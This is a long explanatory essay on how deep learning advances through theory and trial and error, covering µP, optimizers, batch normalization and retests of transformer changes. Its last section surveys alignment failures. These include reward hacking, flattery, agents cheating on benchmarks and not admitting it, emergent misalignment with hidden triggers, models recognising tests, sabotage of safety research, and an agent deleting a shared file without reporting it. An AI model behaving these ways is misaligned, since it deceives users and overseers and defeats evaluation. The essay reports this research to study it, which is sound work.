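Training soon spoils the assumption of random signs, because each update depends on the data. Take a network with one input, one output and *n* units between them, and no rectification. For an input of 1, its output is the sum of *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over all the units. The *u*ᵢ start with variance 1 and the *v*ᵢ with variance 1/*n*. One training step adds *θu*ᵢ to each *v*ᵢ and *θv*ᵢ to each *u*ᵢ, where *θ* depends on the step size and the error. Apart from a small term, the output changes by:

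*θ* Σ*u*ᵢ² + *θ* Σ*v*ᵢ² ≈ *θ*(*n* + 1)

The products *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ had mostly cancelled, but squares are never negative, so their sum grows with the network's width. If *θ* is 0.1, the output changes by about 10 in a network 100 units wide and by about 1,000 in one 10,000 units wide, so a step size that suits the first network is far too large for the second.

The remedy is to start the *v*ᵢ with variance 1/*n*², divide their step size by *n*, and multiply the step size of the *u*ᵢ by *n*. The output then changes by about 2*θ*, or 0.2, at any width.

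These adjustments are an example of the maximal update parameterization, or µP. Yang and Hu derived it for a different purpose in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). They wanted to know whether an infinitely wide network could learn features, which it cannot do when the neural tangent kernel describes its training. They considered every way of scaling the starting weights and step sizes by powers of the width. They proved that any choice that neither makes training unstable nor leaves the network unchanged leads to either feature learning or a kernel method, but never both. The standard settings lead to a kernel method. With µP, every layer learns as much as it can without making training unstable.

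If training looks the same at every width, the best step size should be the same too, so a developer can find it on a small network and copy it to a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Tensor Programs V*. With standard settings, the best step size for a small image-recognition network changed by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. With µP, the best step size at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

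They then tuned BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, by trying 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter model and using µP to copy the best one across. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The tuned BERT-large had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Training failed when they copied settings across without µP.

The training settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters came from a search on a model 168 times smaller. The search used 7 per cent of the compute of the final run. The tuned model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for the baseline. But the baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the tuned model needed more precise arithmetic to train at all, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better settings.

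Slides by Yang and colleagues compare large models to the Manhattan Project and the space programme, where each test was so expensive that people had to do the calculations first. Microsoft's *µTransfer* describes the method as a result of fundamental research. That account fits the linear model, and in this case the dates support it. Many developers of open language models have since used versions of µP. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, add that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it used µP, and that the GPT-4 report cites the work.

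### Is µP right for the right reason?

Yang and Hu's theorem concerns networks that become infinitely wide while the number of training steps stays fixed. In practice, the number of steps is large compared with the width. Yang and colleagues also noted that the small network must be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, but that if its performance matched too, nobody would need the large one. They could not explain why the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than performance does.

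*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a precise condition for when tuning on a small model beats tuning directly on a large one with the same compute. If the loss approaches its limit as *n*^−α as the width *n* grows, and the best setting approaches its own limit as *n*^−β, then β must be greater than α/2. The factor of 2 appears because a small error near the best setting raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the error. The original theory does not guarantee that this condition holds. In one artificial task, the best step size under µP seemed to have settled as width increased, then changed abruptly at a width of 8,192.

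Five years after Yang and Hu's paper, Hayou gave the first proof that the best step size converges under µP as width grows, but only for networks without nonlinear activations such as rectified units. Experiments also cast doubt on the original explanation of why µP works. µP assumes that a layer's updates line up closely with its inputs at every width, but Kosson and colleagues found that in language models this held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay kept the network's changes consistent across widths, and µP's main effect was like that of a longer warm-up.

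µP is also less special than its inventors thought. Yang and colleagues argued that it should be the only scaling that lets settings carry over, and *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) contains a related uniqueness theorem that depends on what it calls a generous assumption. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters, and found that settings could carry over with all four scalings they tried. The standard starting weights did better than µP once each type of layer had its own step size.

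In their best recipe, the step size is inversely proportional to width in every layer except the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four differences between µP and a standard scheme in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, and arrived at nearly the same recipe. Almost all the benefit came from the embedding layer's larger step size. But their standard scheme already reduced the other layers' step sizes as width grew, so they did not test whether that reduction matters.

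The theory's basic reasoning explains this result fairly well. A lookup does not add up *n* terms, so its step size need not shrink. Theory seems to have identified the right quantities to adjust, but experiments were needed to find which adjustments matter in a real training run. The same is true of depth. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) found that µP's settings do not always carry over to deeper networks, but do so much more reliably if each layer's contribution is divided by the square root of the number of layers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extended the approach to separate settings for each part of a network.

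### Diffusion models

In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues proposed a way to generate pictures based on non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that are still changing. A drop of ink in water spreads out until no trace of its shape is left. A program can do something similar to a picture by repeatedly adding a little random noise:

new *x* = √(1 − *β*) × old *x* + √*β* × noise

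Here *x* is the brightness of a pixel and the noise has variance 1. If *β* rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, about 0.6 per cent of the original signal remains at the end.

Undoing all this at once would be very hard, but if each step is small enough, the reverse step also has a simple form, a bell curve whose centre depends on the current picture. A network therefore only has to learn to remove a little noise at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and runs the steps backwards.

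For several years few people used the method, because rival methods made much better pictures. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon got good results with a closely related method they had derived from statistics. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made the 2015 method competitive by using a stronger image network, with attention, and training it to predict the noise in a picture.

They also departed from the theory by giving every noise level equal weight in training, instead of the weights specified by the derivation. On a standard set of small pictures, this improved a measure of the difference between generated and real images from 13.51 to 3.17, where lower is better. The derived weights gave a better estimate of how probable the real pictures were, which was the purpose of the derivation, but people wanted pictures that looked right.

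Diffusion models resemble Newcomen's engine in that their principle came from physics, but they couldn't work until good enough parts were available. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion to generate the molecular structures it predicts.

### Shampoo and Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately, as though the weights were a long list. But a layer's weights form a matrix, and Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer used this fact in Shampoo, an optimizer they published in 2018:

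change in weights = −step size × *L*^(−1/4) *G* *R*^(−1/4)

*G* is the gradient, arranged as a matrix. *L* and *R* are running totals of *GG*ᵀ and *G*ᵀ*G*, which record how large the gradients have been in each direction. Suppose the first gradient has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary gradient step would move the weights 100 times as far in one direction as in the other. *L* and *R* both have 100 and 0.01 on their diagonals, and raising these to the power −1/4 gives 0.316 and 3.16. Multiplying *G* by both of the resulting matrices gives 1 and 1 on the diagonal, so Shampoo moves the weights equally far in both directions.

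Gupta and his colleagues proved that Shampoo converges when the error is bowl-shaped, which a deep network's error is not. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, leaves out Shampoo's running totals and directly equalises the singular values of each update, after applying momentum. In theory, such a step reduces the error fastest for a given limit on how much it can change the layer's output. But Jordan developed Muon for public contests to train small networks as quickly as possible. Its fast approximation only brings the singular values close to 1, because greater accuracy did not help. Moonshot later trained its Kimi K2 model with Muon, after adding a safeguard to stop attention scores from growing too large.

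Theory suggested the form of these optimizers, and testing them against others showed which were worth using. Simon and colleagues count both among the theoretically motivated optimizers, but also list as an open problem why Adam and Muon outperform simpler rules on language models. Ghosh and colleagues found that Muon spreads its progress over many more directions than Adam does, so their explanation of why settings carry over fits Muon less well.

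### What the successful derivations have in common

Most of these derivations concern the size of signals and updates during training. The sum of many random terms behaves the same way whether the network is trained on X-rays or French text, so theorists could ignore what the network learns, which is the hardest part of the problem. Diffusion theory also defines the network's task, but the network still has to learn from examples what a face looks like.

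The derivations for starting weights and µP also address failures that show up within a few training steps, so a mistaken calculation is easy to catch. Theory is most valuable where trials are expensive. A developer can try twenty step sizes on a small network but not on the largest one. None of these derivations predicted how good the finished model would be.

### The case for learning mechanics

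Simon and colleagues see such results as the start of learning mechanics, and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without rectified units, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.
2. Very large networks become simpler to describe in the limit, much as the gas laws describe a huge number of molecules without following each one. Infinite width is the main example.
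3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws, including scaling laws.
4. Theorists can work out how some settings depend on one another. µP is one case. Another is the rule that doubling both the step size and the number of examples per step leaves simple gradient training almost unchanged.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Two quite different diffusion models, given the same starting noise, can produce nearly identical pictures.

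One of the laws in the third group is easy to see in the one-parameter network, whose error is (2*w* − 10)². The curvature of this error, the rate at which its slope changes, is 8. Training diverges if the curvature is more than 2 divided by the step size, so the limit for the step size here is 0.25. This is why 0.05 worked and 0.3 did not. In a deep network the curvature changes during training. When each step uses all the data, the curvature typically rises to 2 divided by the step size and then stays close to that value. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops there, but not why it rises in real networks.

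The fifth line of evidence is perhaps the least secure, because how similar two networks look depends on how researchers compare them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that theory plays a small part in daily practice.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that able people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that researchers can measure everything inside them, and that many more people now work on the problem. They tell those who think language models are too complicated that a theory of one part, such as the step size, is useful without a theory of the whole. Others say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology, and think all three are necessary.

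They also consider whether AI will understand itself before people understand it. They expect human experts to work with AI on the theory for some time, and argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, finds this last reply the weakest. The reviewer is not convinced that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning, and is even less convinced that there will be a broad or useful one, since most of the work so far explains results that people already knew. The reviewer accepts µP as an exception but notes that someone could have found it by experiment or from a toy model. The calculation with *u* and *v* supports the point about a toy model, although Yang and colleagues used it to illustrate a theory they already had. The reviewer also reports that engineers say academic theory has not helped them with language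 models. That is hard to reconcile with the number of language models that have used µP, unless the engineers regard it as a rule of thumb.

A commenter on the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about the best models, the complexity that matters is probably in the data, and theorists should study that. Zhang's experiment with random labels gives this some support, because changing only the labels determined whether the networks generalized. Simon and colleagues want theories of both training and data. The reviewer objects that generalization must also depend on the learner, and LSTMs and transformers do improve at different rates on the same text.

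## How reliable is knowledge gained by trial and error?

If theory plays only a small part in daily practice, most of what engineers know about deep learning comes from trying things and keeping what works. At one of the field's main conferences in December 2017, two researchers complained about the quality of this knowledge and started a public argument.

### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award for an earlier paper on kernel methods. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, because its practitioners had many tricks that worked well but understood few of them.

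In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also considered the criticism dangerous, because he blamed a similar insistence on guarantees for the field's long neglect of neural networks. He compared that attitude to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

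In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that he did not think the problem was a lack of theory, or that mathematics for its own sake would help. He was worried about teaching. Experts like LeCun had learned from an unusual number of experiments, but they talked about whole models instead of small building blocks, so their work looked something like magic to newcomers. He wanted simple experiments and theorems to pass on what the experts knew. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention," and added that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments. They objected to experiments whose only purpose was to beat a benchmark, and wanted controlled ones, like a physicist's, that test an explanation.

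LeCun was partly answering a demand for theory that Rahimi and Recht say they had not made. His list of examples is also less one-sided than he suggests, because the steam engine came before thermodynamics but after the discovery of air pressure. His warning about provable methods was fair, given how long the field had preferred them. But the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* points out that starting where the light is makes sense for someone who wants to understand the ground as well as find the keys.

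One of the speech's examples turned out to be wrong. Rahimi had argued that the training algorithm was fragile, citing a case where training failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague found that the failure came from an ordinary bug, in which the change rounded one of the Adam optimizer's settings from 0.999 to 1 and made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht published the correction within about a week.

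### Why does batch normalization work?

Part of the speech concerned batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced at Google in *Batch Normalization* (2015). The method rescales each unit's sums within each small batch of training examples. Suppose a unit's sums for four pictures are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Subtracting their mean, 5, and dividing by their standard deviation, about 2.24, gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these values by one learned number and adds another, so it can restore the original scale if that works better. With this method, an image-recognition network reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

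Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns to use the outputs of the layer before it, but that layer is also changing, so each has to keep adapting to new inputs. If an update added 10 to all four sums in the example, the rescaled values would not change.

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested whether batch normalization works by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. The researchers trained a network with batch normalization and added random noise to the rescaled values, changing the noise at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in an ordinary network without batch normalization. If stability were the reason the method worked, the benefit should have disappeared. But the noisy network trained almost as well as a network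 with batch normalization and no added noise, and much better than the ordinary network. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

Stable inputs may not be quite what Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers updated, which is closer to the idea of a layer having to adapt. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than those without it, but still trained better.

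Santurkar and colleagues' own explanation was that batch normalization makes the error a smoother function of the weights, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step. They proved a version of this under certain conditions. But *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found no evidence that the error is smoother along the path training takes, at least when every step uses all the data. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, called the method poorly understood and suggested that it fits even an untrained network to the shape of the data. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, gave a counterexample to a related claim that they attribute to Santurkar's paper.

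Throughout this dispute nobody doubted that batch normalization worked. The method came from a mistaken idea and experiments showed that it was useful, so it was not purely a product of trial and error. Believing the mistaken idea could still have discouraged people from trying other ways of rescaling that let the inputs shift even more than in an ordinary network. Santurkar's group tried some of these, and the networks trained about as well as they did with batch normalization.

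### An improvement credited to "divine benevolence"

Shazeer, from the transformer team, took a different approach to explanation. The small network that follows attention in a transformer multiplies each word's list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried adding a third matrix, *V*:

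output = [*f*(*xW*) × *xV*] *W*₂

Here *f* is the simple function, and the program multiplies the two lists in the brackets entry by entry. If *xW* is (2, −1), *xV* is (3, 4) and *f* replaces negatives with zero, the result in the brackets is (6, 0). The first list acts as a gate that controls how much of the second gets through.

Shazeer made the layers a third narrower so that the extra matrix added no parameters or computation. The loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636 with SwiGLU, a version with a smooth *f*. In repeated shorter runs, the gap was at least five times the typical variation between runs. Even a version with no *f* beat the standard design. He wrote that he had no explanation and attributed the designs' success, "as all else, to divine benevolence."

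SwiGLU is now common in open language models, but a partial explanation of its success came only six years after it was introduced. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analysed two-layer networks using the neural tangent kernel. Such a network learns some patterns quickly and others slowly, and the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates largely determines how long training takes. They proved that gating, which SwiGLU uses, reduces this ratio. In experiments with GPT-2 and other models, gating sped up training but hardly changed the gap between errors on training examples and on new ones. The proof assumes random inputs and a kernel that stays fixed, so it is only suggestive evidence about real language models.

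### Retesting changes to the transformer

SwiGLU has held up unusually well. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 published changes to the transformer, using the same code and nearly always the same settings, in models with about 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The exceptions were mainly small changes such as SwiGLU, changes that made the model bigger or slower, and changes that originated in the code used for the retest.

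A retest can fail because the new version contains a mistake, so the team wrote to the inventors of 12 of the methods. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was right. A retest can also fail because each method needs its own settings. The team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps. Fixed settings probably favour the ordinary design, since people have spent longer tuning it. But Fedus and colleagues argued that a useful change should not depend on delicate tuning, and that if settings were the main problem, more of the methods should have happened to do well.

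In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained the unchanged model three times with different random choices to see how much its score varied by chance. Its average over 12 benchmarks ranged from 48.15 to 48.53. Of the 19 changes they list at 1.2 billion parameters, seven scored within that range, six were worse and six looked better. The paper lists 20 methods, with eight in the range, because it includes the unchanged model in both counts.

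With so many comparisons, some will look good by chance. If all 19 changes were useless and each had a 5 per cent chance of seeming to matter, at least one would do so 62 per cent of the time. A strict correction divides the 5 per cent by 19. Only two of the gains survived it, Softpick and HybridNorm. Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again at 3 billion parameters:

| Version | What it changes | Score at 1.2 billion | Score at 3 billion |
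|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| HybridNorm | Moves some of the rescaling steps | 49.0 | Failed to train |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Rescales queries and keys, and uses another of Shazeer's gates | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| Sigmoid attention | Lets attention weights add up to any total | 32.2 | 31.9 |

HybridNorm failed in all three attempts at the larger size. The seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, but their order changed. Softpick dropped from first overall to sixth, and the combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU rose from seventh to first. Small experiments therefore seem more reliable for showing whether a change helps than for ranking the changes that do.

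The choice of measurement also mattered. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4 per cent higher than the baseline's, but it scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks, which someone who looked only at the loss would have missed.

These results are fairly rough. Zhao and colleagues ran most of the changes only once, and three runs are too few to measure the baseline's variation precisely. At 3 billion parameters they ran the baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have made every change look somewhat better. Their version of HyperConnections, one of the changes that failed, left out part of the original design because their code could not support it. Even so, two groups have now found that most of the published gains they checked did not carry over to a common test.

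### How papers explain their gains

Often the gain was real but came from something other than the new idea. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of language-model designs that seemed better because they had been tuned more carefully. When researchers tuned all the designs equally well, a plain LSTM, hardly changed since 1997, performed best. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and likewise found that fair tuning removed most of the advantage claimed over AdamW, a standard version of Adam. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast.

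Luck can make a method look better than it is. In tests of *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for detecting faked medical images, one configuration scored 87.0, the best in the study. Two repeats scored 76.5 and 74.5, and the average was no better than that of a version that did not learn.

Lipton and Steinhardt identify four bad habits among researchers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to find out which change produced a gain, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words with misleading associations. Their main example of the first habit is internal covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift, yet another paper later stated as "well-known" that it makes deep networks hard to train. Their example of mathematics used to impress is a proof in the paper that introduced Adam. The proof was for bowl-shaped errors, which deep networks do not have.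 It later turned out to be wrong, but people kept using Adam because it worked.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) agrees that the covariate-shift explanation seems invalid, but considers it no worse than thousands of equally vague claims researchers make every year. By this standard, Shazeer's joke was good practice because it kept readers from mistaking a guess for a finding.

There is a reasonable case for tolerating some of this. Lipton and Steinhardt say that AlexNet's designers published without testing every component, and that several components later proved unnecessary. This slightly overstates the example, since the AlexNet paper did include some ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that waiting might not have been worth it, because the result was so important and the experiments so expensive. They also accept that the people who invent methods need not be the ones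 who explain them, but they argue that many of the missing checks would take only a few extra days.

### What sharing and competition catch

The field has made enormous progress despite these habits, so something must be filtering out the mistakes. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) credits the combination of shared data, shared code and open contests. Eight years after the alchemy speech, Recht largely agrees in *metascience of pull requests* (2025), and regrets that so few people study why the combination works so well.

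Shared code lets other people find bugs, and competition gives them a reason to look. Practitioners also drop methods that don't help them. Few of the changes that Fedus and colleagues retested had ever been widely used, so the retest mostly confirmed a judgement that engineers had already made. The methods engineers use are probably much more reliable than those a typical paper recommends.

This filter has gaps. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between getting similar numbers when someone reimplements a method and reaching similar conclusions under a different set-up. Rerunning shared code is easier than either test, and a method can pass it while helping only in its inventors' own code. Sharing is also incomplete. Recht notes that researchers can learn only so much from experiments on a model with published weights if nobody outside the company knows what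 text it was trained on. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarks as the only mechanism that moderates the field's research, but says it is unclear why their rankings should be reliable after so much reuse.

A more basic limit of ablations is that they can show that a part helps without showing why. Removing batch normalization shows that it helps, but every rival explanation predicts that result. Distinguishing between the explanations took a purpose-built experiment, such as Santurkar's noise test. An ablation also measures what a part contributes alongside other parts that people have already adjusted to suit it. Rahimi and Recht observed that engineers change a network's design until the usual optimizers can train it. On such a network, an optimizer that reduces the training error faster may give worse results on new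 data, but that is little evidence of how well it would work with networks designed around it.

Trial and error gives good evidence that a method works under the conditions people have tested, if they repeated the test and tuned the alternatives fairly. It gives weaker evidence of why the method works or where it will stop working. HybridNorm passed a strict statistical test with 24 layers and failed with 28. Theorists had shown in 2020 that rescaling after a layer, as HybridNorm partly does, can let signals grow with depth, and Zhao and colleagues think this caused the failure. The theory gave a reason to worry about deeper versions, but researchers had to train the 28-layer model to find out that it was too deep.

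## Can alignment be learned by trial and error, as capability was?

Engineers learned to build capable networks without being able to explain them, because trials and contests corrected enough of their mistakes. Many people at AI companies hope to learn alignment in much the same way. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and knowing that they do.

Trial and error worked for capability under four conditions:

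1. Trials were cheap. Krizhevsky could retrain AlexNet in less than a week on a computer in his bedroom.
2. The score tracked the goal. A program that gives the right labels to photographs it has never seen is good at labelling photographs.
3. Failures were visible, since anyone could compare the program's answers with the correct ones.
4. Mistakes were recoverable. A bad network wasted some time and electricity, and its designer tried again.

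### Training from human feedback

The most successful alignment method so far met these conditions fairly well. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might answer a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, which was trained to do what the user asks.

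About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, such that:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, using this reward:

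reward = *r* − *k* × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The constant *k* sets the size of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the model could start giving answers unlike any that the contractors had ranked, and the scores for such answers are unreliable.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI found these figures by trying the method, and no theory had predicted them. It soon used a similar method for ChatGPT.

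### The case for iteration

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that rapid progress in science and engineering usually requires constant testing against some source of "ground truth", and that for AI safety this source is mainly experiments on real models. Without experiments, researchers may spend years on problems that never arise and overlook real ones. Anthropic also thinks this research needs the largest models, because some dangers and remedies may not appear in smaller ones.

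OpenAI applies a similar argument to releasing products. In a 2025 statement of its approach to safety, it said it had once expected AI to become transformative at a single moment, and had therefore treated early models such as GPT-2 with disproportionate caution. It now expects a continuous series of systems, and wants to learn from people's use of each one how to make the next one safe.

LeCun has compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI with asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built one yet, and engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable by refining them. The comparison is consistent with what he said in the alchemy dispute about building things before explaining them. But engine makers could run a turbojet on a test stand until it broke, and investigators could examine the wreckage after a crash, so his example meets all the conditions that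 are in doubt for alignment.

### When the score and the goal come apart

When human approval is the score, a model can raise it without doing the task. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed to be grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

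Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the general effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then selected answers that the imitations scored highly. As the selection became stronger, the imitation's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When a program simply picks the best of many answers, the large model's score follows this formula quite closely:

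true score = *d* × (*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the originals, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to 0 when *d* is 10. A developer who saw only the imitation's score would not know when to stop.

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with a real product. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, its usual tests had looked good, and users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI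 had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Optimists can fairly point out that the public noticed this failure at once and OpenAI reversed it within days. Users could notice it because most people recognise flattery, but they would find it much harder to spot a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large program.

Agents that carry out tasks on a computer can also earn a high score by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges that required finding a hidden string of text. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding the cheating, the success rate was 26.1 per cent. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the logs from Cybench, a benchmark of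 similar challenges.

An obvious and easily tested remedy is to tell the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more often, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

### Emergent misalignment

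Some failures appear in behavior unrelated to anything the developers changed. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When they then asked the model about topics other than programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice to a bored user.

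The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6 per cent. The effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code with the user explaining that it was for a class on computer security. So the code itself was apparently not the cause, and the model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant deceiving its user.

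Before publishing, Betley's group showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers found highly surprising. This is weaker evidence than wrong forecasts made in advance, but it is still good evidence that experts at the time would not have predicted the effect.

In another version of the experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and rarely without it. Anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have judged it safe.

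Researchers found remedies quickly, again by experiment. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could restore a model's behaviour. Later that year, Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also tried to sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This resembles the result with the security class.

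The problem persists. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat went on to misbehave more seriously. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching the models.

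### Tests that a model can recognise

A hidden trigger is especially worrying if it is the absence of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

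A model might cheat on 20 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognised 90 per cent of tests and mistook 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, it would cheat on 2 per cent of tests and 18 per cent of real tasks. No one could detect this difference from the test results alone.

Models' ability to recognise tests may already affect attempts to train misbehaviour away. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and it was less likely to act covertly when it reasoned this way. The training probably helped, but part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of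 tests.

Models also do not reliably report their own behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Tests can miss a rare failure even if the model never detects that it is being tested. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent has about a 14 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a perfect record cannot rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about two million failures.

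### Cheating rates and a shelved release

Developers have nevertheless made progress on failures they can measure. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

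| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
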